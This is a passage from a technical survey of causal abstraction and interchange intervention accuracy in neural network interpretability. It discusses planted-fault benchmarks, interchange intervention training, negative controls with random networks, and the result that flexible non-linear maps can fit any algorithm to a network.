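In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) did so in Llama-3.2-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters. They gave it a long list of numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about a hundred numbers, the probabilities it assigned to the next number closely matched the true distribution. When they varied the mean from 300 to 700 and kept the standard deviation at 100, the activations traced a curve.

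To make the model behave as if the mean were 500, they moved activations from the 300 end of the curve towards the 700 end. A straight path gave the right mean but far too large a spread, while following the curve moved the mean and kept the spread close to 100. In causal abstraction terms, the activations that map to "the believed mean is 500" form a fibre with within-value differences, because they lead to different spreads. Adding the believed standard deviation as a second variable would separate these activations, as would restricting the alignment to the curve.

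This is better evidence than a successful regression, but Sarfati and colleagues moved activations in the last layer, where only a normalisation and a linear map separate them from the output probabilities. The variable is therefore close to the output itself. Their work also covers only numerical lists. For ordinary text, *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) searched the features of a pretrained language model for clusters with the geometry of beliefs over a few discrete states. Prediction and intervention both supported that interpretation in only one cluster.

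### From stochastic to deterministic natural latents

John Wentworth and David Lorell study a more general form of the question, which is whether a variable that is only statistically linked to the data always has a deterministic substitute. They start with two observables, $O_1$ and $O_2$, such as two parts of a system. A latent is a further variable $\Lambda$ that may help explain them. It is a stochastic natural latent if these three quantities are zero:

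$$I(O_1;O_2\mid\Lambda),\qquad I(\Lambda;O_2\mid O_1),\qquad I(\Lambda;O_1\mid O_2).$$

$I(A;B\mid C)$ is the information that $A$ and $B$ share once $C$ is known. The first quantity is zero when $\Lambda$ accounts for everything the observables have in common. The other two are zero when each observable alone reveals as much about $\Lambda$ as both together.

A deterministic natural latent must satisfy the first condition, and each observable must also completely determine the latent's value. The last two quantities then become the entropies $H(\Lambda\mid O_1)$ and $H(\Lambda\mid O_2)$, the uncertainty about $\Lambda$ that remains after seeing one observable. In the approximate version, the quantities only have to be small. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* uses "approximately determined" to mean that this remaining entropy is close to zero.

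Suppose two sensors always agree on whether a machine is on, and their readings are otherwise unrelated. "On or off" is then a deterministic natural latent. Adding the result of an unrelated coin toss makes the latent only stochastic, because neither sensor reveals the toss, and dropping the toss makes it deterministic again. As *Natural Latents* (2025) explains, an exact natural latent exists only if the observables are independent given some feature that both of them determine, so an exact stochastic latent can always be replaced with a deterministic one.

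The approximate case is much harder. The theorem states that there is a constant $C$ such that, for any two observables with finitely many values and any latent $\Lambda$, some function $\Gamma$ of the observables satisfies

$$I(O_1;O_2\mid\Gamma)+H(\Gamma\mid O_1)+H(\Gamma\mid O_2)\;\le\; C\,\big[I(O_1;O_2\mid\Lambda)+I(\Lambda;O_2\mid O_1)+I(\Lambda;O_1\mid O_2)\big].$$

On 22 August 2025, Wentworth and Lorell published a proof with a factor of about 9 in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, but one step turned out to be invalid and they couldn't repair it. Lorell published a new proof with $C = 1771$ on 11 August 2026. Language models helped write it, and the proof checker Lean verified it. Other contributors have since lowered the constant to 96 and shown that it can't be below 1.948.

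With a constant factor of 96, the theorem is informative only when the original errors are tiny. Even a small factor wouldn't guarantee a useful variable. Suppose a network has two activations that each hold $X$ plus independent noise of standard deviation 1, and the observables are their signs. As a stochastic latent, $X$ has a total error of 0.41 bits. A constant latent has a total deterministic error of only 0.16 bits, so it satisfies the theorem, but it carries no information and can't usefully replace $X$. If $X$ is $+3$ or $-3$ instead, its error falls to 0.024 bits. The sign of the first activation is then a deterministic latent with an error of 0.027 bits, and it matches the sign of $X$ 99.87 per cent of the time.

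The theorem also concerns distributions, not interventions. Suppose the network's output depends only on the first activation. The natural latent still treats the two signs symmetrically, even though swapping the second activation never changes the output. Natural latents can therefore suggest a high-level variable, but an intervention is needed to show whether the network uses it.

### Whether the new variable answers the original question

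Redefining a concept can make the mapping exact but leave the original question unanswered. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a hiring network uses applicants' age, coded as over or under 40. A researcher finds an activation whose sign controls the decision and matches the age group 84 per cent of the time. If the researcher redefines the concept as the sign of this activation, the network implements it exactly, but this doesn't answer the auditor's question about age.

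The researcher can answer this objection by reporting both how exactly the network computes with the new variable and how closely that variable follows the original concept. The auditor learns more from these two results than from a single IIA of 0.841, namely that the network always acts on the sign and that the sign is a fallible indicator of age. The second result requires only labelled data, so the researcher can measure it on new applicants without more interventions.

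This reply is convincing as long as the researcher examines the gap in detail. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 for applicants with conventional careers and 2 for those who changed profession, the sign matches age 97.7 per cent of the time in the first group and 69.1 per cent in the second, even though IIA for the sign is 1 in both. The mismatches may also suggest a better name for the variable. If most of them are younger applicants with long work histories, for instance, the network may be tracking years of experience, which the researcher can test next.

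## Experiments on systems whose mechanism is known

A trained network may have an IIA of 0.84 instead of 1 because the high-level model is wrong, the alignment picks out the wrong activations, or the activations follow the concept only loosely. Researchers can't tell which from the score alone. To learn how each error affects the score, they need systems whose mechanism they already know, so that they can introduce one error at a time.

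Méloux and colleagues used a model of the genes that divide a fly embryo into segments, and planted three kinds of fault in its causal abstraction. The only rule in their high-level model is that a strong signal from the gene Wg in one cell switches on the gene Fz in the neighbouring cells. For a wrong hypothesis, they reversed this rule. For a poor alignment, they linked the high-level target to two cells that aren't neighbours. For a noisy link, they added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.4 to the Fz levels, where any level above 0.5 counts as "on". When both neighbours are off, this noise makes at least one look on about 20 per cent of the time.

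### Ten systems and more than thirty metrics

The gene network is one of ten simulated systems in their benchmark. The others include a gas of 128 particles described by the ideal gas law, a population of individual predators and prey described by two equations, a transistor circuit described by Boolean logic, and the MOS 6502 processor. Another is a small transformer built from a program by the Tracr compiler. For each system, Méloux and colleagues wrote a correct high-level model and alignment by hand, then made at least one incorrect version. The transformer ranks a list of numbers, and one of its incorrect models ranks them in reverse.

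They scored these pairs with more than thirty metrics. Some compare only ordinary outputs, some compare how outputs respond to changed inputs, some measure the information in internal states, and some use interventions. They rescaled errors to run from 0 to 1 and expected a good metric to give correct abstractions an error of at most 0.10 and incorrect ones an error of at least 0.15. Metrics based on causal abstraction best separated correct from incorrect abstractions. Several information-theoretic metrics gave high errors even to correct abstractions.

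Méloux and colleagues also propose a new metric, the causal abstraction error (CAE). It is an average distance of the kind discussed earlier, but unlike IIA, it compares intermediate variables as well as outputs. It also sometimes overwrites the unmapped variables, which the high-level model ignores, with random values. If the high-level model is right to ignore them, the result should stay the same, so any change counts as an error.

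Six further tests each contain one subtle flaw. A metric detects the flaw if its scores for the correct and incorrect versions differ significantly over 100 runs:

| Flaw in the high-level model | IIA | CAE without overwriting unmapped variables | CAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores a resource that affects the prey population | Missed | Missed | Detected |
| Ignores a backup path to the output | Missed | Missed | Detected |
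| Gives an intermediate variable the wrong values | Missed | Detected | Detected |
| Adds a causal link that doesn't exist | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| Uses the wrong threshold for a state that no input produces | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| Leaves out a causal link that exists | Missed | Detected | Detected |

The third test shows how a faulty model can have perfect IIA. The low-level system computes $m = 2x$ and then $z = m + 3$, while the faulty model computes $m = 3x$ and then $z = \tfrac{2}{3}m + 3$. Suppose the base has $x = 1$ and the source has $x = 4$. Replacing the base's $m$ with the source's gives $m = 8$ in the system and $m = 12$ in the faulty model, but both output 11. The outputs match for every pair, so IIA is 1. CAE detects the fault because it also compares the values of $m$.

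This flaw appears only if the alignment $\tau$ is fixed in advance. If $\tau$ multiplied $m$ by 1.5, the faulty model would be exact. Researchers who build $\tau$ by running both models on the same inputs would make this relabelling without noticing, so the test detects wrong labels more than a wrong mechanism.

The backup path is a more serious flaw. The output is "$m$ or exactly one of $a$ and $b$", but the high-level model treats $a$ and $b$ as irrelevant. The second condition is never met in ordinary runs, so swapping $m$ doesn't reveal it. The flaw matters in practice only if some future input could switch the path on.

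Two results for IIA are puzzling. In the fifth test, the models differ only in a state that no input produces, so swaps between ordinary inputs shouldn't reveal the flaw. In the sixth, the system computes $m = 2x + 1$ and $y = 1.5m + 0.5$, while the faulty model computes $y = 3x + 2$ directly from $x$. Swapping $m$ from a source with $x = 3$ into a base with $x = 1$ makes the system output 11, but the faulty model predicts 5, so IIA should detect this flaw. The benchmark probably uses a different procedure from the usual one to select swaps. The first three misses do follow from the definition of IIA.

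Thirty interventions were enough to detect most of the incorrect abstractions, but the number needed depends on how often the models disagree. If they disagree on a fraction $p$ of interventions, a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one disagreement requires about $3/p$ interventions, or roughly 30 when $p$ is 0.1 and 3,000 when it is 0.001. Méloux and colleagues confirmed this pattern with compiled transformers of increasing size, where the required number grew as the error became rarer, not as the network became more complex.

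### Training a network to have a chosen mechanism

Most of these systems aren't neural networks, and a compiled transformer differs from a trained one because most of its weights are zero. Interchange intervention training (IIT) produces trained networks with a known mechanism. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, first posted the method in 2021. The researcher chooses a high-level model and an alignment, then trains the network to minimise

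$$\sum_{b,s}\mathrm{Loss}\Big(\mathrm{IntInv}(\mathcal{H},b,s),\;\mathrm{IntInv}(\mathcal{L},b,s)\Big).$$

IntInv is the output of an interchange intervention with base $b$ and source $s$. Interchange intervention training (IIT) minimises its loss by adjusting the network's weights, while distributed alignment search minimises a similar loss by adjusting the alignment. If the loss reaches zero, every one of these interventions gives the output the high-level model predicts.

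Geiger and colleagues illustrate the method with a tiny network for "p and q", different from the rotated one described earlier. It has

$$h_1 = 0.45\,p + 0.05\,q, \qquad h_2 = 0.05\,p + 0.5\,q,$$

and outputs True when $h_1 + h_2$ exceeds 1. It is right on all four inputs, but 6 of the 32 possible swaps fail, so IIA is 81.25 per cent. For example, when both inputs are True, $h_1$ is 0.50 and the sum is 1.05. Replacing $h_1$ with 0.45, from a source where p is True and q is False, lowers the sum to exactly 1, and the output becomes False. This is a within-value difference, as in the rotated network.

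A single IIT training step on one pair of inputs fixes all six failures and makes the abstraction exact. The fibre still contains variation, since $h_1$ is either 0.50 or 0.55 when p is True, depending on q, but the two values now have the same effect in every context.

They also trained an image network on a harder task. Each image shows four handwritten digits, and the one at the top left determines which of the other three the network should report. The test images put digits in positions where they never appeared during training:

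| Training method | Accuracy on test images | IIA on test images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0% | 20.6% |
| Ordinary, plus classifiers that read the digits from the aligned activations | 0.0% | 20.5% |
| Ordinary, plus new images made by swapping digits | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| IIT | 93.9% | 94.9% |
| IIT plus classifiers | 96.0% | 96.6% |

Training the aligned activations to reveal each digit did not, on its own, improve the network's accuracy or its IIA. IIT greatly improved both, but about one in twenty swaps still failed on test images. The network therefore has only approximately the mechanism that the researcher tried to train into it, and an experiment that uses such a network should report the remaining error.

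IIT also never swaps activations outside the alignment, so these may carry part of the computation. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) describe a network that should compute $3x + 2$ in one aligned unit. Every swap of that unit can produce the expected output while two other units still affect the output. Their strict version of IIT adds a second loss that penalises any departure from the correct output after a swap of an unaligned part.

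Gupta and colleagues used strict IIT to build *InterpBench*, a set of 86 transformers with known mechanisms, mainly for comparing methods that search for the parts of a network responsible for a task. They trained the 16 main ones until every tested swap of an aligned part gave the predicted output and no tested swap of an unaligned part changed it. With ordinary IIT, some unaligned parts still had large effects. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) used strict IIT to train transformers with two to six layers to implement the same program. Both projects aim for exact realisation, so neither shows how scores change as the link between activations and a concept weakens.

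### Sixty-four explanations of the same observations

Even with a perfect alignment, ordinary inputs may not reveal which concept a unit follows. Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, measured this problem with images of three handwritten digits in red or green ink. A digit counts as large if it is at least 5. The first digit is a pointer. If the pointer is small, it selects the left digit of the other two, and if it is large, it selects the right one. The correct answer is whether the selected digit is large. In the images an auditor observes, every large digit is red and every small one is green.

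In the simplest version, each digit has its own small network that ends in a single binary unit, and another network computes the answer from these three bits. This bottleneck fixes the alignment, so only the meaning of each bit is unknown. A bit could be on when its digit is large, when the digit is red, when it is both, or when it is at least one of the two. These four rules agree on every image the auditor sees, so with three digits there are $4^3 = 64$ candidate models consistent with the observations.

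The candidates produce the same observations, so an auditor who relies on observation reports the same model whichever is true, however many images they collect. If two candidates disagree on a fraction $\delta$ of interventions, that model's error rates against them must add up to at least $\delta$, so at least one is $\delta/2$ or more. For interventions that change up to two variables, the most different candidates disagree about 72 per cent of the time on average. The auditor therefore mispredicts, on average, at least about 36 per cent of these interventions for some network consistent with the data.

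The limit disappears if the data includes digits with mismatched ink. Khanzadeh and colleagues tested this with ordinary image networks that had no bottleneck. They changed one variable at a time, for which the lower limit from observation alone is 25 per cent, and counted how often the network's output differed from the answer based on shape:

| Share of training digits with mismatched ink | 1,000 images | 10,000 images | 60,000 images |
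|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 in 100 | 49% | 45% | 15% |
| 1 in 10 | 37% | 8% | 3% |

The networks in the first row had learned to use ink colour, although they made no errors on new images of the kind they were trained on. More data helped only when it included cases that distinguish shape from colour.

Interventions can settle the question without new training data. Khanzadeh and colleagues start with all 64 candidates, choose an easy-to-run intervention for which the candidates' predictions differ, run it on the network, and discard every candidate that predicted the wrong output. They stop when the remaining candidates make the same predictions for every allowed intervention. With image edits that change up to two variables, this never took more than six interventions. Whenever the true model was among the candidates, the final prediction was correct for every allowed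 intervention.

The procedure can fail badly when the true model is missing from the candidates. Ten networks were trained so that the pointer's bit reported the digit's size but the output read the pointer through a separate path. The bit was right for 99 per cent of digits with mismatched ink, so a classifier would have supported the intended explanation, even though the output ignored the bit. With swaps of the bits allowed, the procedure still ended in agreement every time, but its conclusion was always wrong for interventions that changed up to two variables. All 64 candidates predict that flipping the pointer's bit can redirect the network, so testing this prediction would not have helped the procedure choose between them. Twenty random interventions exposed the error in 93 per cent of cases. Researchers should therefore run some random interventions as well as those that separate their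 favoured hypotheses.

One group of networks also had an unplanned within-value difference. Only one in a hundred of their training digits had mismatched ink, and the networks' bits for such digits varied with the handwriting. Two large green digits could therefore have different effects, and for 8 per cent of the images no candidate matched the network. The true extent of the difference may be greater, because Khanzadeh and colleagues took the majority answer over five different digits whenever an edit replaced a digit.

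### Planting a noisy concept on purpose

None of these studies varies the overlap or within-value difference in a planted concept and measures IIA at each level. Méloux and colleagues use only one noise level per system, and the noise doesn't always produce much overlap. In their transistor circuit, voltages within 0.5 volts of 0 mean "off", those within 0.5 volts of 5 mean "on", and the noise has a standard deviation of 1.5 volts. With this noise, a voltage of 0 stays in the "off" range 26 per cent of the time, moves to the "on" range 0.1 per cent of the time, and otherwise has no assigned value. Their gas simulation does vary density gradually, but this is closer to partial coverage. The ideal gas law has a CAE of 0.023 at low density and close to 1 at high density, where the particles interact too much for the law to hold.

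Other researchers have varied similar quantities without interchange interventions. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) varies the angle between the directions that represent a concept and an irrelevant feature in synthetic data. As the angle shrinks, standard classifiers for the concept become much more sensitive to the irrelevant feature, while their accuracy changes by at most 0.03. *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) varies the share of wrong concept labels in training and finds that, as this share rises, correcting a network's concepts improves its answers less.

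Khanzadeh and colleagues come closest in a newer version of their experiment, where ink varies continuously from green ($c = 0$) to red ($c = 1$). They trained the unit for each digit in six networks to output

$$\tanh\Big(3\big[\cos\phi\,(2D-1)+\sin\phi\,(2c-1)\big]\Big),$$

where $D$ is 1 for a large digit and 0 for a small one. The angle $\phi$, which they chose at random, sets how much the unit depends on ink instead of size. Their high-level model includes ink as a variable, so it can describe this mixture exactly.

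A researcher could use the same networks to study a noisy concept by leaving ink out of the high-level model. Up to 45 degrees, the sign of the unit always matches the digit's size, although its value varies with the ink. Beyond 45 degrees, a large green digit and a small red one can produce the same activation. If all hues are equally common, the sign is wrong with probability $(1-\cot\phi)/2$, which is 21 per cent at 60 degrees and 50 per cent at 90.

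A full study would also need to plant the other possible causes of a low score. Take a network that should output $X$, the two-valued concept from the earlier noisy network. Three different errors, calculated here rather than measured, each give an IIA of 0.875:

| Planted error | Setting | Which swaps fail |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong hypothesis | The network reverses its answer on one base in eight | Those with an exceptional base |
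| Poor alignment | The researcher swaps a direction 30 degrees from the one that holds $X$ | Those with certain combinations of base and source |
| Noisy link | The activation is $X$ plus normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.87 | Those with a source whose noise flips the sign |

The second row assumes that the network also stores an unrelated feature of the same size at right angles to $X$. If the error were less than 22.5 degrees, every swap would succeed, so IIA wouldn't reveal the poor alignment.

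The study would vary the size of each error, alone and in combination, and whether the noise depends on the context. At each setting, researchers would measure IIA with the planted direction and with the one found by distributed alignment search, separately for each concept value and for matched and unmatched sources. They could then check how often the pattern of failures identifies the planted cause.

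Researchers should also score a wrong high-level model at every noise level, because the right model may also score low. In the network that compares two noisy concepts, noise with a standard deviation of 5 reduces the right model's IIA to about 0.513. If a wrong model scores 0.5, they would need over 6,000 independent swaps for the difference to reach two standard errors.

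## Negative controls and the danger of flexible mappings

A negative control applies a method to a system that lacks the thing the method is meant to detect. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis of the time found brain regions that appeared to respond, because it tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar false positives from research on neural networks, including some from causal methods.

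For interchange interventions, the natural control is a network that can't do the task. An algorithm that always gives the right answer can't be an exact abstraction of a network that often gives the wrong one. The experimenter runs the whole procedure, including the search for an alignment, on such a network. If IIA is still high, a high IIA on a working network is weak evidence too. The easiest control to build is a network with the same architecture and random weights.

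### Any algorithm fits any network

Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for a rotation, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require one. Any invertible map $\phi$ of a layer's activations could take the rotation's place:

$$h_{\text{new}} = \phi^{-1}\big(P_0\,\phi(h_b) + P_1\,\phi(h_s)\big).$$

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter and colleagues prove that this freedom makes the definition empty. Their theorem has five assumptions:

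1. The possible inputs are countable, as they are for text and digital images.
2. Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
3. At every layer, each possible output has at least one activation pattern that produces it without a tie.
4. The network is large enough to give each high-level variable its own neuron, in the right order, with a neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

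For any algorithm that solves the same task, there are then invertible maps, one per layer, under which every interchange intervention succeeds.

The assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random weights satisfy the second assumption with probability 1, if we ignore rounding. The third assumption can fail in language models, whose last layer may be too narrow to make every word the top prediction, but Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that this is rare in practice.

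The proof builds the maps layer by layer:

1. Give each high-level variable one coordinate of the new basis and leave at least one coordinate unused.
2. Choose $\phi$ so that every activation pattern that arises before a swap at this layer gets a different number in every coordinate. Each coordinate then identifies the whole pattern, so anyone with the right table can read the value of any high-level variable from it.
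3. Consider a swap between two inputs. The swapped coordinate identifies the source and the unused coordinate identifies the base, so together they determine the answer that the algorithm predicts.
4. Let $\phi^{-1}$ send this mixture to an activation pattern that makes the network give that answer. Because small changes to a pattern leave the answer unchanged, uncountably many patterns would do. There are only countably many mixtures, so each can have a pattern of its own and the map stays invertible.

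The map is a giant lookup table that computes the algorithm's answer by itself. The network only has to turn the chosen pattern into an output.

The fifth assumption matters less than it seems because it covers only runs without a swap, where $\phi^{-1}$ undoes $\phi$ and the network gives its ordinary answer. When the base and source differ, the map can determine the output even if the network is usually wrong.

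In the noisy network, a flexible mapping could hide the fact that a link is only probabilistic. Suppose there are 1,000 inputs, all with different values of the noise $n$. Aligning the concept $X$ with its own neuron gives an IIA of about 0.841. If a lookup table instead maps that neuron together with the one holding $n$, every swap between different inputs succeeds. Only pairs in which an input is its own source can fail, so IIA rises to about 0.9998, even though the network still gets 15.9 per cent of its answers wrong when nothing is swapped.

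The trick works only if the layer has a spare coordinate. If $X$ is aligned with the single activation $h$ that holds the sum, each swap replaces the entire layer, so the map and its inverse cancel out and IIA stays at 0.841 for every invertible map.

### High scores from random networks

Even if a perfect map exists, it may be impossible to find, so Sutter and colleagues tried to learn one. They compared maps based on single neurons, rotations and a flexible, non-linear reversible neural network. Their first test used the hierarchical equality task and a three-layer network with sixteen neurons per layer.

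On the trained network, rotations reproduced the drop in IIA at the third layer that the original DAS experiments had found. With the reversible network, IIA was almost perfect at every layer. The third layer had therefore kept the values of both comparisons, in a form that a rotation couldn't isolate. No two of the 1.28 million inputs had the same activations, but inputs with different comparison values came within about 0.015 of each other at that layer, compared with 0.16 in the input space. With real-valued activations, strict overlap may disappear once the map is flexible enough to use very small differences.

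The same kind of map reached an IIA above 80 per cent on networks with random weights in the best of five runs. Guessing would score about 50 per cent.

The second task was indirect object identification. Given "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", a language model should continue with "Juana". The high-level model has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is named first or second. Sutter and colleagues tested it on Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the two largest sizes learned the task. With the reversible network as the map, IIA was 100 per cent for randomly initialised models of every size.

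Another experiment used networks with a known mechanism. The task was to decide whether the middle of three pairs of objects matched and at least one of the outer pairs did too. One algorithm checks "first and middle" and "middle and last" separately. The other first checks whether either outer pair matches, then combines the result with whether the middle pair matches. Sutter and colleagues used interchange intervention training to build each algorithm into a network, then tested both networks for both algorithms. At the layer they had trained, when the mapping was a rotation, the right algorithm scored perfectly and the wrong one scored about 0.75 in one network and 0.65 in the other. When the mapping was a reversible network, both algorithms scored almost perfectly in both trained networks.

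This last control is stricter than a random network. Both networks answered more than 99.9 per cent of inputs correctly, so a researcher couldn't have rejected the wrong algorithm by checking the network's accuracy.

One algorithm, the model of hierarchical equality that stores the identity of the first object, stayed near 50 per cent with every map, although a perfect map should exist according to the theorem. When Sutter and colleagues reduced the training set from 1.28 million interventions to 1,000, the reversible network scored over 99 per cent on those 1,000. It could memorise a small set, but probably lacked the capacity for the much more complicated map needed for the full set.

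### Flexibility and tolerance are different freedoms

A researcher who studies imperfect links between activations and concepts has two ways to accept more high-level models. Write $V$ for the set of maps the researcher allows and $\varepsilon$ for the share of failed swaps the researcher tolerates. A high-level model $\mathcal{H}$ passes if

$$\max_{\phi\in V}\,\mathrm{IIA}(\mathcal{H},\phi)\;\ge\;1-\varepsilon.$$

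Enlarging $V$ can raise the left side, and increasing $\varepsilon$ lowers the right side. The theorem addresses only the effect of enlarging $V$. If $V$ contains every invertible map, the left side is 1 for every algorithm that solves the task, so the test excludes none of these algorithms, even when $\varepsilon$ is zero.

Researchers who tolerate imperfect IIA can accept wrong models when $V$ is small. In the experiment with planted algorithms, a researcher who used rotations and accepted any IIA above 0.7 would have accepted the wrong algorithm for one of the two networks. With a threshold of 0.8, the researcher would have rejected the wrong algorithm for both. The theorem doesn't specify where to set this threshold, which depends on how well wrong models score.

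When a concept is only probabilistically realised, a researcher who gets an IIA of 0.841 can either accept the failures or look for a more flexible map that removes them. Accepting them is usually safer, because others can then see the shortfall and investigate its cause. A more flexible map may remove the failures by computing part of the algorithm itself, and readers can't tell this from the final score.

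Sutter and colleagues consider only deterministic high-level models without causal loops and leave stochastic ones to future work. Their construction suggests that the problem would remain in stochastic models. If the high-level model copies $X$ to the output correctly 84 per cent of the time, a lookup-table map could send 84 per cent of the mixtures for $X=+1$ to patterns that produce $+1$ and the rest to patterns that produce $-1$. The overall frequencies would match, whatever the network normally did with $X$. This is an inference from the proof, and a stochastic version of the theorem would also have to specify how closely the network must match the model in each context.

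### Simpler maps, new inputs and random baselines

Restricting the map to rotations blocks the lookup table, and it worked fairly well in these experiments. For the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the score with a rotation rose during training at roughly the same time as the model's ability to do the task. But the restriction assumes that networks encode concepts in linear subspaces, and where this is false, a rotation can miss a concept that the network uses. Rotations also sometimes gave a higher IIA than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that even rotations can learn part of the task.

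A researcher could report how the score changes with the map's complexity instead of fixing one kind of map. The Pythia model began to learn the task around training step 3,000. When the map was an eight-layer reversible network, the score was almost perfect at every stage, including before training, while maps with one or two layers reached that score only later in training. The simplest map that works is therefore more informative than the best score. However, nobody has a principled way to decide how much extra accuracy justifies a more complex map. Researchers who train classifiers to read concepts from activations have debated the same trade-off for years without settling it.

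Testing on new inputs catches maps that memorise, provided the new inputs don't repeat what the maps memorised. In the main Pythia experiment, the test sentences were new but could contain names from the training sentences. When Sutter and colleagues used separate sets of names, they could no longer find an alignment for the randomly initialised model. The trained model still scored perfectly with the non-linear map and reasonably high with a rotation. This is the best evidence in the paper that a flexible map can find real structure in a model.

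Testing the map on new inputs is not enough by itself, though, because the random networks for hierarchical equality also scored over 80 per cent on test interventions not used to train the map. A likely reason is that a random layer preserves most of the information in its input, so a flexible map can learn to compare the objects itself. Such a rule also works on new objects.

To measure this effect, the researcher repeats the search on a random network, keeping the architecture, data and class of maps the same, and compares its score with the trained model's. With the eight-layer map and shared names, the random Pythia network already scores 100 per cent, so a perfect score for the trained model provides no additional evidence. The difference between their scores is informative when the names are separate.

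*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends comparisons with random networks but calls them a low bar, and lists alternatives for narrower questions. For example, randomising a single block tests whether the result depends on what that block learned, and using a partly trained network tests whether it depends on the later stages of training. The random-network baseline also helps interpret an IIA of 0.84 for a noisy concept. If random networks score 0.80 under the same procedure, most of the gain from 0.5 to 0.84 does not require a learned mechanism.

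### Many perfect explanations of one network

Even simple maps don't guarantee a single answer. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute XOR, with two hidden layers of three neurons, small enough to search exhaustively. For two different XOR algorithms, they tried every way of assigning the intermediate variables to groups of neurons. After removing assignments that only narrowed the range of another, they found 159 with perfect IIA, including some for each algorithm.

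They also searched in the opposite direction, first looking for parts of the network that compute XOR on their own. They found 85 such parts, with an average of 536 consistent interpretations per part as a circuit of logic gates. Together, the two searches produced more than 45,000 explanations, most of them incompatible with one another.

The median number of perfect assignments rose from 8 to 3,700 as the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons each. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of perfect assignments, at least up to four gates.

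These counts probably exaggerate the disagreement. Méloux and colleagues treat the same algorithm in two places as two incompatible explanations, but a network can hold two copies of a value, in which case both explanations are partly right. XOR also has only four input combinations, so few swaps can separate the candidates. The two algorithms with perfect scores are harder to dismiss. Zaghw and colleagues point out that exact agreement under interventions doesn't even determine where a network represents each variable.

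Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers who only want to predict or control a network may not need a unique explanation. That is reasonable for interventions like those already tested, but less so for new situations, where two explanations with perfect scores can make different predictions.

### Inputs outside the tested set

An abstraction can also be exact on every tested input and still be wrong about the cause. Suppose a network has two binary inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$. One hidden neuron copies $x_1$ and another copies $x_2$. The output copies the first neuron, so it depends only on $x_1$. Suppose also that the experimenter tests only the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1).

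One high-level model is a chain of three variables, each copying the one before. The mapping aligns the first variable with $x_2$, the second with the hidden neuron that copies $x_1$, and the third with the output. The model is right on both inputs, (0, 0) and (1, 1). It is also right whenever the experimenter sets the hidden neuron, because the output follows that neuron in both the network and the model. But in the model, the cause of the output is $x_2$ instead of $x_1$, so on the input (1, 0) it predicts 0 while the network outputs 1.

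One response is to add the condition "$x_1$ equals $x_2$" to the explanation. This is a sensible way to report partial coverage, and it makes every prediction correct. But the explanation is still wrong about the mechanism, because $x_2$ has no effect on the output. Changing $x_2$ alone would expose the mistake, but that creates an input outside the tested set.

No finite set of tests can guarantee that an abstraction will hold on new inputs. If we give the $N$ tested inputs extra labels from 1 to $N$, we can build a network that matches the original on those labels but changes its answer when the label is $N+1$. Any abstraction that passed on the original network still passes all $N$ tests on the new one, but fails on an input labelled $N+1$. Generalisation therefore needs an assumption about which networks are plausible or which inputs will occur, and a random-network baseline can't supply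 that assumption.

### Comparing sets of implementations

If many algorithms fit a network and many networks fit an algorithm, we learn little from a yes-or-no verdict on one pairing. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva instead ask whether two networks use the same algorithm, even if nobody knows what it is. They count two algorithms as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

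Their procedure creates variants of each network by altering parts that don't affect its behaviour on the task. It then checks whether a network's activations are at least as similar to those of its own variant as to those of the other network. Similarity here means how well a linear map can turn one set of activations into the other. Let $q_1$ and $q_2$ be the shares of comparisons in which the first and second networks are at least as close to their own variants. The score, called congruity, is

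$$1-\lvert q_1+q_2-1\rvert.$$

If the networks use the same algorithm, each network's own variants should win about half the time, which gives a score near 1. If each network's own variants always win, the score is 0.

Sun and Toneva tested this on transformers that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms, four based on sorting and two on counting, and built 100 networks for each. Networks with the same algorithm had high congruity. Average congruity was 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting, so the score also reflected how closely the algorithms were related. Earlier studies had found that GPT-2 and Pythia models use different circuits for indirect object identification. Average congruity on this task was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them.

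The theorem also applies to this approach, because an algorithm's set of implementations still depends on flexibility (which alignments a researcher allows) and tolerance (how far the algorithm's output may differ from the network's). Sun and Toneva note that if every alignment is allowed, almost any network counts as an implementation of any algorithm, and comparing the sets becomes pointless. Their experiments avoid this by measuring similarity with linear maps, so they too depend on an assumption about how networks encode information.

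## What imperfect accuracy means in trained language models

Suppose 70 per cent of interchange interventions on a language model succeed. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, ask whether the high-level model is then mostly right or completely misleading. The average can't settle this, because the failures could come from a noisy link, from partial coverage, or from the trained model using several mechanisms at once. Researchers have therefore started to look at which interventions fail as well as how many.

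### Different algorithms for different inputs

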